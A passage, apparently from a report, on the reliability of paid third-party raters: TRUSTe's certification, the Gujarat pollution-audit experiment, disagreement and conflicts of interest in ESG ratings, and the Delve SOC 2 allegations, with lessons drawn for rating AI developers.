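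A later case did concern the quality of the checks. TRUSTe ran an FTC-approved programme that certified websites' compliance with the children's privacy law, which restricts tracking on sites aimed at children. New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe scanned clients' sites for trackers but left out most or all of their children's pages. TRUSTe also accepted clients' assurances that the trackers it found were lawful, without verifying them, according to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017). TRUSTe settled for $100,000. The attorney general described the action as the first against a privacy compliance company over children's privacy, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement with the New York Attorney General* (2017). By then TRUSTe had been certifying websites for about twenty years.

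### Factory audits in Gujarat

Edelman's data show that the seal was a poor guide, but they can't show how TRUSTe would have behaved if its clients had not chosen and paid it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested that kind of question in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

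Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the normal system the factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. Under the rules, the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

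Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They placed 233 of them, picked at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised, enough to cover the cost of measuring and leave a small profit.
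- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, independent inspection of a sample of cases, which tests the first inspector. The staff measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

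The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

### What the auditors had been reporting

Audit reports under the normal system were largely fictional. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that passed without looking too good.

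Across all pollutants, auditors under the normal system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at those they audited under the normal system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

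About 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year under either system, and these may have been among the dirtier ones. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of factory that failed to file, and their conclusions about false reporting stayed the same.

Pollution also fell, though less sharply. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups and found pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also affect the average, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network all four economists belong to, puts the reduction at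 28% for air and water pollutants together, which makes the result for air sound firmer than it was.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the board's records suggest why. When its inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the power, compared with fewer than 10% when a factory was less than 50% over the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty, but a factory slightly over the limit could receive an accurate report and carry on as before.

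### Which part did the work

The experiment does not show how much each part contributed, because every factory under the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. Auditors who were paid more but never checked could keep the money and invent readings as before. If back-checks were added but factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the measurements.

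Some evidence hints at the effects of individual parts of the new system. Pollution reported by auditors under that system rose suddenly at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, while reported pollution in the comparison group stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, although something else could have changed at the same time. Some auditors also became more accurate at factories under the normal system after a surprise back-check at one of their clients, which is tentative evidence that the risk of exposure improves accuracy even when the client is still paying.

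The Gujarat experiment provides much stronger evidence for its full package of reforms than for any one part. That is a problem for proposals to reform paid ratings that include only some of the parts. The plan Congress considered for bond raters, for example, had random assignment but no back-checks like those in Gujarat.

Gujarat adopted much of the package. Since 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors to factories across the state at random, and the factories pay a fixed fee. The new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The statewide adoption was not a second test of the reforms, however. The original experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could start colluding with auditors in the longer run. Members of the team have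 since run related trials in India, including one in Surat, where a market in pollution permits with continuous emissions monitoring cut particulate emissions by 20–30%. That result is encouraging for pollution control, but the trial tested a replacement for auditors' readings, not a way to make auditors honest.

India's national government has also taken up random assignment. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued environment audit rules in August 2025 that require auditors to be assigned to projects at random, but two other clauses refer to audits that the project's own developer assigns. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, so they do not settle whether an auditor's income will depend on the company it inspects. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

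### What a test of AI raters would need

The TRUSTe seal now covers AI. The company, now called TrustArc, launched a Responsible AI Certification in March 2024, according to MediaNews4U. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* offers clients an assessment, a list of gaps, help with closing them, a letter of attestation and an annual review. The assessment covers qualities including "Safe" and "Secure and Resilient". A comparison like Edelman's could show purchasers whether products with the seal leak less data or resist attack better than similar products without it.

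Such a comparison needs a measurable fact. For a customer-service chatbot, it might be the share of 1,000 standard attacks that make it reveal another customer's records. The measurement has to apply to one version of the product and its safeguards. It should also cover what the seal promises, or the rater can respond, as TRUSTe did, that the tester measured something else.

To learn whether different terms would make AI raters more accurate, researchers would need an experiment like Gujarat's, with a second inspector who has the same access as the rater and is not looking for work from the developers in the sample. The inspector should also test the version that customers use, without warning. A developer that knows when the rater is coming can switch on stricter filters, just as Gujarat's factories could run their pollution controls harder on the day they knew the auditor was coming.

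Somebody must also have the power to assign the raters. Gujarat's board could order a factory to accept an auditor because the law already required an audit. No developer has a commercial reason to give up its choice of rater, but a health service, a large insurer or a group of purchasers could make doing so a condition of business. They could collect a flat fee from each supplier, assign the raters at random and spend part of the money on back-checks.

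If raters wrongly passed 29% of products under the usual terms and 5% under the new ones, an experiment with about 40 products in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Separating the effects of assignment, pay and back-checks would take several times as many products. There are enough chatbots and hiring tools on the market for that, but too few developers of the most advanced models for any randomised comparison. A regulator could still assign these developers' raters by lot and back-check the results, but the evidence that this makes raters more honest would have to come from other products and from Indian textile mills.

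## ESG ratings: disagreement, disclosure and commercial ties

TRUSTe and Gujarat's auditors were paid by the companies they inspected. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) raters grade companies on matters such as pollution, working conditions and board independence, but investors pay for most of their ratings. Fund managers use the ratings to pick shares and to market funds as responsible. If fees from rated companies were the only source of bias, ESG ratings should be largely free of it.

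### How a rater builds a score

Unlike a credit rating, which covers only the risk of default, an ESG rating combines dozens of qualities, and each rater decides which to include. In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) sort the evidence raters use into policies and programmes, outcomes, and controversies. A written ban on child labour is a policy, a yearly injury rate is an outcome, and a lawsuit over a toxic spill is a controversy. The three raters they studied, MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters (whose ESG business later became Refinitiv), each employed more than 150 analysts to collect and judge this evidence.

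ESG analysts work from what companies publish, and some raters also send out questionnaires. The rater turns each piece of evidence into a number, combines the numbers for each issue, and weights the issues to reach a total. Refinitiv gives each company a total from 0 to 100 by ranking it against others in its sector on environmental and social matters, and against others in its country on governance, so a company's score can rise because its rivals got worse.

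Companies leave many questions unanswered, so raters also have to estimate. Christensen and colleagues suggest that raters tend to assume the worst when a company is silent about an issue that matters in its industry, and to assume average performance when few of its competitors report on it either.

### Six raters, 924 companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Its main results come from the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014. It measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall perfectly together and 0 means one set doesn't help predict the other.

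Berg and colleagues found that the average correlation between pairs of ESG raters was 0.54. The lowest was 0.38, and the highest, between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG, was 0.71. For credit ratings, they calculated a correlation of 0.99 from older data after converting the letter grades to numbers. A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could be below average on another ESG rater's scale.

The raters disagreed even about some public facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, yet the raters' scores on that point correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, the correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG was negative, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

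To find out why the raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of their indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They estimated how much weight each rater gave each category, and could reproduce the published ratings closely. They then split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | Example | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
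| Scope | One rater counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying and labour practices, but one cares more about lobbying | 6% |

How much each source contributes to the disagreement depends on the statistical method. With a different technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight still mattered little. Investors can reasonably differ about scope and weight because they care about different things. Disagreement over measurement is more worrying, since the raters are trying to describe the same quality in the same company.

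Part of the disagreement between ESG ratings comes from what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect. A company that scores well with a rater in one category tends to score well with that rater in the others, even after controlling for the company and the category. This effect explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who covers a whole company forms a general impression of it. Another, which came up in conversations with S&P Global, is that some raters will not give a good score on a question the company left unanswered, whatever the company does in practice.

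### Two AI developers in opposite order

Suppose two raters have the same three facts about two AI developers:

| Fact | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected topics that its safety policy covers | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Test attacks that its product resists | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Renewable share of its electricity | 70% | 50% |

Both raters grade safety and electricity and weight them equally. Rater 1 judges safety by the policy and gives A 90 for safety and 70 for electricity, an average of 80. B gets 40 and 50, an average of 45. Rater 2 judges safety by the attacks, which gives A an average of 50 and B an average of 65.

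The raters rank the developers in opposite order solely because they differ in measurement, and neither has made a factual mistake. Different weights can also reverse a ranking. If Rater 2 gave electricity three quarters of the total, A would lead again, by 60 to 57.5. A hospital worried about its patient records needs Rater 2's safety score, which neither rater's overall grade would show.

### How much disagreement matters

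Disagreement among ESG raters limits how accurate they can be, although agreement would not prove them right, since the big credit raters were wrong about mortgage securities together. If all the ESG raters were measuring a single underlying quality equally well, with independent errors, an average correlation of 0.54 would mean that each rater's scores had a correlation of about 0.73 with the truth, which is far from worthless. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also find some signal in the scores, especially in their relationship with stock returns.

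If raters' errors were independent, averaging several raters' scores would improve accuracy a good deal, but the errors are probably not independent, since the raters read many of the same company reports.

Berg and colleagues argue that rating shopping does not apply to ESG raters, because investors pay for the ratings. But a company can still choose which score to advertise. If a company is exactly average on whatever the six raters have in common, the best of its six scores would, under the same assumptions, typically put it in the top fifth. An AI developer with six grades could put the best one on its website without having paid anyone for it.

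### Why more disclosure can mean less agreement

Christensen and colleagues found that MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics disagreed more about the ESG ratings of companies that disclosed more. They had expected this result, which came from 30,700 yearly observations of 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016. In credit markets, raters disagree less about companies that are more open. Making companies disclose more may therefore not reduce disagreement among ESG raters as it does among credit raters.

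Companies that disclose more may differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at what happened when a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory. Disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to disagreement about other companies.

They think disclosure increases disagreement because raters fill gaps in similar ways but interpret facts differently. If a company does not publish its injury rate, all three raters may assume the rate is bad. Once it does, each has to decide whether the figure is good for the industry, and whether to look at injuries, deaths or days lost. Some of the agreement lost through disclosure was therefore only a shared guess. Raters might also agree more about AI developers if those developers disclosed less, but the ratings would be based on less information.

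Christensen and colleagues found that environmental and social ratings drove the result. They suggest that governance is different because investors agreed long ago on what good governance looks like. But Berg and colleagues found that the six raters agreed least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. Disclosure may still add less disagreement about governance, but investors' agreement on good practice evidently does not lead raters to grade it alike.

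In a later summary of the research, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi report that raters disagree less about inputs, such as whether a diversity policy exists, than about outcomes, such as the share of women a company employs. They worry that this will push raters towards measuring inputs. A rater whose customers complain about inconsistent grades can make them more consistent by checking for policies, but this rewards checklist compliance. In the example above, both raters could have agreed that Developer A's policy covered nine topics, and its product would still have been the easier one to attack.

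### The advantage of a reporting department

Large companies tend to get better ESG scores. They may behave better, or they may just have more staff to write reports and answer questionnaires. The way raters treat missing answers can produce a gap in scores even between companies that behave the same.

Until 2020, Refinitiv gave companies half marks on certain measures they did not report, as Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) describe in *Is History Repeating Itself?* It then began giving zero for those measures. Suppose two equally careful AI developers would each earn 70 out of 100 on every one of 100 measures. The larger one reports on all of them and scores 70. The smaller one has time to report on only 60. It would average 62 with half marks for the other 40, and 42 with zeros.

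Giving a zero for undisclosed data encourages companies to report. Otherwise, a company could withhold its worst results and still receive half marks. But the zero also makes the score partly a measure of how much a company discloses. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* finds that larger companies still have an advantage in Refinitiv's scores, although Refinitiv says it has minimised the problem.

*The influence of firm size on ESG score* (2022) finds that larger companies score higher with every rater it covers, by an amount that varies between raters. When it groups companies by rater and industry, many of the groups show no significant link between size and score. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore reflect the industries in which large companies operate.

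According to a research summary from the University of Waterloo, companies that signed a pledge by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, performed worse on ESG than other companies but had higher ESG ratings. The signatories apparently scored higher because they volunteered more information.

### Conflicts that survive when investors pay

Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris in 2019, and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG rating business later that year. Investors still paid for the ESG ratings, but many of the rated companies were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings.

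In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) compared more than 25,000 ratings from before and after credit-rating agencies bought ESG raters. The ESG ratings of the new owners' existing credit-rating clients then rose by about 17% of a standard deviation of the scores from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics, roughly enough to lift a company from the median to the 57th percentile. The increase was larger for companies that did more credit-rating business with the new owner. It was smaller for companies with transparent ESG disclosures or many long-term institutional investors, where outsiders were more likely to notice a generous grade.

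The clients later issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and paid less to borrow. Moody's and S&P were also better able to keep their credit-rating business. Clients don't pay for their ESG scores, but a client unhappy with its score can take its credit-rating fees elsewhere.

Li and colleagues find that the ESG ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news, which makes favouritism the more likely explanation for the higher scores. The ratings should have become better at predicting that news if credit analysts had passed private information about their clients to their new ESG colleagues, who then raised scores that had been too low. Li and colleagues could not establish whether the scores rose through analysts' individual judgments or through changes to the rating methods.

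Other side businesses create similar ties. Christensen and colleagues note that MSCI sells ratings and also uses ESG data to build stock market indexes, and that Sustainalytics also sells advisory services. A rater that sells advice to a company it grades has a reason to keep that company happy, even if investors buy the grade. These ties are reasons for suspicion, but the evidence that they have changed any grades is weaker than for the credit-rating ties.

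*The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) finds that companies get higher ratings from a rater when the two share a large institutional shareholder. When a change in the rater's ownership created such a link, that rater then raised the company's rating and other raters did not. Linked companies with high initial ratings often performed worse on ESG matters later. Moody's similarly gave more favourable ratings to companies in which its own large shareholders had invested.

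### The scores that changed afterwards

Investors who pay for a grade may want more from it than accuracy. Many ESG investors hope that responsible companies will earn higher returns, so a rater can attract customers by showing that companies with high scores did well on the stock market.

Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared two copies of Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017, one downloaded in September 2018 and the other in September 2020. Between the downloads, Refinitiv had changed its method and applied the new one to past years. The median score was 18% lower in the later copy, and only 70% of the companies in the top tenth were the same in both.

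The original environmental and social scores did not predict returns. In the revised data, a company whose score was one standard deviation higher later had returns about 0.94 percentage points higher a year. Companies whose shares did well in a given year tended to have their scores for that year revised upwards. A fund manager testing a strategy on the revised scores would therefore have seen a profit that nobody could have made with the scores available at the time.

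The changes continued between 9 February and 23 March 2021, when 86% of the historical scores changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6% of companies. Most of these changes were small. Some could be a side effect of relative scoring, because correcting one company's data can move its competitors' ranks, but the three researchers attribute most of them to changes in how Refinitiv combined the data. They think Refinitiv plausibly rewrote the scores to show a link with returns, but they infer this from the pattern of changes and Refinitiv's incentives.

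Refinitiv called the claim that it had made changes secretly "patently false", according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* A Refinitiv spokesperson said that the 2020 method came out of customer feedback and meetings that began in 2019, that many clients had taken part, and that the company had announced the method in a press release. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, but the study already describes the 2020 change as announced. Its allegation of secrecy concerns the later revisions, which the spokesperson's reported explanation does not cover.

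In March 2020 Refinitiv told users that it would make scores permanent after about three years, and in 2021 it extended the period to five. It also began selling dated copies of its past scores as an extra subscription. A company that relies on a risk score when buying AI could protect itself more cheaply by saving a copy of the score and the rater's method on the day it signs the contract.

### What the new rules require

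*Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to ESG raters since 2 July 2026. Raters need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also supervises them, and must disclose their methods and sources of information, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Regulation on environmental, social and governance rating activities published* (2024).

Existing raters that wanted to stay in the market had until 2 November to apply. Since then, according to ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026), fund managers and other third parties have been able to distribute a rater's grades only if the rater is on ESMA's public register. The register temporarily includes raters whose applications are still pending, so a listing does not yet show that ESMA has approved the rater. Small raters can use a lighter temporary regime if they stay within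 at least two of the three limits given in ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*: a €5 million balance sheet, €10 million in turnover and 50 employees.

The regulation also requires a rater to keep consulting, auditing and credit rating in a different legal entity from its ESG ratings, though it can rely on internal safeguards for some other activities. Legal separation alone would not have prevented the problem Li and colleagues found, because Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris as a subsidiary, and a subsidiary's managers still answer to a parent that earns credit-rating fees. The rules for managing conflicts matter more, and the European Commission added detail to them in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission clarifies rules applicable to ESG rating providers* (2026).

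ESMA had already tried to remove or clarify draft requirements that were arguably too burdensome or ambiguous, according to its *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025).

Britain is moving more slowly. Its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed rules on transparency, governance and conflicts of interest in December 2025, and the regime is due to start in June 2028.

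Publishing rating methods should help investors see which issues a rater covers and how it weights them. It will help less with measurement, the largest source of disagreement, unless raters also disclose the individual indicators behind a score. Berg and colleagues suggest requiring raters to map their data to a common list of categories, so that an investor could compare two raters' product safety scores directly and replace one with the other. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

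### ESG scores and AI developers

None of the 64 categories in *Aggregate Confusion*, which uses ratings from 2014, is about AI. The closest are product safety and "Privacy and IT", and the six raters treated them very differently. A product safety score one standard deviation higher raised a company's overall MSCI rating by about 0.43 standard deviations, more than any other category did, but barely changed its S&P rating. Refinitiv and Moody's ESG had no indicators in the privacy category. Raters have revised their methods since, and MSCI varies its weights by industry, but an investor still cannot assume that a high ESG score reflects safe products.

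A company-wide score also dilutes any findings a rater makes about AI. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Alphabet, whose score also covers its advertising business, data centres, workforce and board. If a rater gave AI conduct 5% of the total weight and a company's mark for it fell from 80 to 0, the company's overall score would drop by four points out of 100. The company could offset that loss by raising its mark from 50 to 70 on an issue weighted at 20%.

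Catastrophic risk fits into ESG ratings even less well. Three of the six raters had indicators for "Systemic Risk", but in ESG ratings the term usually means danger to the financial system. A rater could add a category for catastrophic harm from AI, but many ESG ratings are meant to measure risks to the company, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $5 trillion, the expected cost to those people is $5 billion a year. Shareholders' expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value, which a rater could reasonably treat as minor.

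A developer preparing to sell shares to the public has to describe its business, governance and risks in far more detail than a private company does, which gives ESG raters much more information. If the pattern that Christensen and colleagues found holds for AI, raters may disagree more about the developer after it lists.

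## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

ESG raters work mostly from what companies choose to publish. An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report can examine a software supplier's settings, logs and staff records, and the software's buyer receives a long description of the tests. But the supplier chooses and pays the accountant. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, alleged that Delve itself had written the accountants' conclusions in hundreds of reports before any accountant had seen the evidence. Delve denies this.

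### From description to signed opinion

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that follow standards set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the software. SOC 2 covers the controls over customers' data, and only an accounting firm can issue the report. The process has five steps:

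1. The company describes its system, including the product, the staff and suppliers who run it, and the measures that protect customers' data.
2. It chooses which of five categories the report will cover. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional.
3. It lists the controls that it relies on to meet the AICPA's criteria in those categories.
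4. It hires an accounting firm and supplies evidence, such as access logs and signed policies. The accountant decides what to test, runs the tests and records the results.
5. Management signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant signs an opinion on the description and the controls.

In a SOC 2 report, the company is responsible for the description and the list of controls, but the tests, results and opinion must be the accountant's own work.

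A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year. A screenshot showing that a laptop's disk was encrypted on 1 March may be enough for a Type 1 report, but it is poor evidence for a Type 2 report because the owner could have switched encryption off on 2 March.

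Accountants test many controls by checking a sample. If one software change in twenty went out without approval and the accountant samples 25 changes, there is about a 28% chance that all 25 were approved. Even a careful accountant can miss a failure this way, which is one reason the report lists the tests.

A SOC 2 examination has no pass mark. The accountant can record exceptions, and can qualify the opinion if they are serious. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, in February 2026, notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", although firms selling help with them may promise it. A buyer who asks only whether a supplier "has a SOC 2" could accept a report full of exceptions.

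SOC 2 examinations mostly do not cover how a model behaves. A hospital can learn from a report on an AI developer whether engineers need permission to open patients' conversations, but the report normally gives no evidence on whether the model recommends a dangerous dose, obeys instructions hidden in a web page or helps somebody build a weapon. The closest category is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but the company can leave it out. Even if the company includes it, the accountant examines the controls the company listed, which need not include any test of the model's answers.

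### Software, templates and bundled auditors

Companies used to send an accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets as evidence. Dozens of compliance-automation firms now sell software that connects to a client's systems and pulls much of the evidence into one dashboard. They also supply template policies and lists of controls. Among the largest firms, Vanta had annual recurring revenue of about $220 million at its 2025 funding round and Drata had $98 million in January 2025, according to Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*.

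The accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy accept that the software saves work, but they worry about how vendors sell it. Some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign an opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with overseas operations, to which they send their clients. Their marketing sometimes refers to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year.

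A purchaser can check whether such volumes are plausible. If an examination takes 80 hours and each examiner works 1,600 hours a year, a firm with ten examiners can complete 200 examinations a year. To complete 2,000, it would need 100 examiners or would have to cut each examination to eight hours. Better software can reduce the 80 hours, but somebody still has to decide what to test and judge the results.

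Referrals also change whom the accountant fears losing. Suppose an accounting firm has 300 clients, each paying $3,000 a year. If the clients came separately, a harsh opinion puts one client's $3,000 at risk. If one software vendor sent all 300, and dislikes delays and bad results, the same opinion could put $900,000 at risk. A vendor that drops strict accountants is shopping for ratings on behalf of all its clients, who may not know about it.

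The profession's rules already cover some of this. An accountant's independence is open to question if the firm accepts unrealistic deadlines or the vendor promises clients favourable outcomes. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the magazine that accountants can be liable for false claims a third party makes on their behalf if they endorse those claims through action or inaction.

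Linton and the other accountants in the article work for firms that compete with the cheap, high-volume providers, so they have a commercial reason to criticize those providers' reports. But their description was specific. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, an audit firm, said any five reports from such a provider would be the same apart from the client's logo. The article appeared six weeks before the public allegations against Delve.

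### What the client bought

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and in July 2025 raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Delve promised to use AI agents to get clients through SOC 2 and similar schemes in days, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc.

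The allegations come from DeepDelver (2026), the pseudonym of someone at a former Delve client who compared notes with staff at other clients. According to the post, *Delve - Fake Compliance as a Service - Part I*, published on 18 March, Delve's "best offer" for SOC 2 was $15,000, which the author's company bargained down to $13,000. The sales staff repeatedly said they could go no lower without making a loss. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added certification to ISO 27001 (the international standard for managing information security) and a 200-hour penetration test (in which specialists try to break into the client's systems).

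The full $6,000 would have paid for 200 hours of penetration testing at $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. The author writes that the company never got the test, because Delve told it an automated vulnerability scan was enough. The low price should have made the client ask who would do the work, but it does not prove that anybody skipped work, since a start-up with $32 million of investors' money can afford to sell at a loss.

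Delve also gave each client a trust portal, a web page where a supplier posts its certificates, audit reports and security answers for customers. DeepDelver says the client company could publish a fully populated page as soon as it logged in, before doing any work, and that the page helped it close deals. DeepDelver also says the page listed the same items after the work was finished, including a penetration test and a data-recovery exercise that had never happened.

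The work consisted largely of accepting forms that Delve had already filled in. These included ten standard risks, three imaginary security incidents and board meeting minutes to which the client added a date. The author estimates that this took about four hours plus two for each employee, or 44 hours for a company of 20 people. Doing the job properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

The author's company also behaved badly. It adopted policies that its staff knew to be inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. It then let Delve's software use those policies to answer purchasers' security questionnaires, and kept quiet when it saw that dozens of the answers were false. Quite a few large purchasers never opened the report. Others asked for the penetration test results or the latest risk assessment, which the company could not produce, and it lost several deals while they waited.

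### Hundreds of matching drafts

In December 2025 several hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email about a company spreadsheet that had been open to the public and linked to clients' draft audit reports. DeepDelver analysed 494 SOC 2 drafts from the leak, 259 of them Type 2, and separately compared the public trust portals of Delve clients that listed only SOC 2.

| Text or list | Where it appeared |
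|---|---|
| A sentence on security software, in the company's description | 493 of 494 drafts |
| A sentence with a grammatical mistake, in the company's description | 492 of 494 drafts |
| A finding that there had been no security incidents to test, with the same word missing | 259 of 259 Type 2 drafts |
| A finding that no key staff or roles had changed | 259 of 259 Type 2 drafts |
| The same list of 51 controls | 321 of 322 trust portals |

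The figure of 493 is the number of leaked reports that share one sentence. That alone does not make them nearly identical, as Sacra and others have described them. DeepDelver does allege much wider copying, in which drafts fell into batches of 100 or more that changed together whenever somebody edited the template.

Shared wording in a description or a list of controls is weaker evidence, because many companies use the same cloud services and start from the same templates. Identical findings are much harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 drafts also stated that the client had lost no customers during the period, so the accountant could not test whether the client deleted departing customers' data. If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers in three months, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 1 in 600,000. If each had a 99% chance, it would still be only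 7%.

Some drafts contained the accountant's tests and favourable conclusions before the client had supplied its own description, network diagram or signature. One draft report was for "sdf", which somebody had typed into the spreadsheet in place of a company name. One client, a subsidiary of a listed company, had written its own detailed description, but the tests in its draft were the same as those in the other clients' drafts and had little to do with that description.

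The Type 2 drafts by Accorp, Delve's usual accounting firm, also included a management statement that mentioned all five SOC 2 categories, although the tests covered only security. Any reader could have checked the statement against the tests.

These were drafts, so their significance depends on what the accountants did next. The pre-written text was a careless placeholder if they tested each client's controls and rewrote the findings, but if they signed it unchanged, buyers were relying on an examination that may never have taken place. DeepDelver compared the drafts with the final reports for two clients, Ziina and Cluely, found no difference except a digital signature, and says the others match too. Two examples are weak evidence for a claim about hundreds of reports. The accountants' working papers would be better evidence, because an accountant who ran the tests should have a record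 of what they sampled and when.

### Delve's explanations

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, rejects the central allegation. Delve says it is a software platform and does not issue audit reports. It collects information from clients, gives auditors a dashboard for reviewing the evidence and provides a draft for the client to edit. Licensed auditors, it says, then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Clients can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network, which it describes as independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use.

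Delve also argues that overlap between reports is normal because most platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls drawn from published standards. It says that auditors supplied the templates it used, and that the board minutes and policies were starting points that clients were responsible for correcting. In response to the claim that only 14 of its integrations collected data automatically, Delve says it has more than 120.

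Delve's tone had changed by early April. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. It was also removing some auditors from its network, stopping any automation involved in audits, putting customers in direct contact with their auditors, and labelling its templates more clearly as starting points.

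Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots. He said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data (including the audit-tracking spreadsheet) and used it against the company. He pointed out that the author had dismissed Delve's AI while admitting that it answered 70% of a security questionnaire, and said the platform ran more than 600 automated tests.

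Sherry adds that some people suspected a link between the author and one of Delve's competitors, and that the post shows signs of AI-generated writing. A hostile author or a stolen document would be a good reason to check the evidence closely, but neither would make the document false. Delve seems to acknowledge that its audit-tracking spreadsheet is real when it complains that somebody copied it. According to an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik told clients in December that human error had made the spreadsheet public and that their audit reports remained valid.

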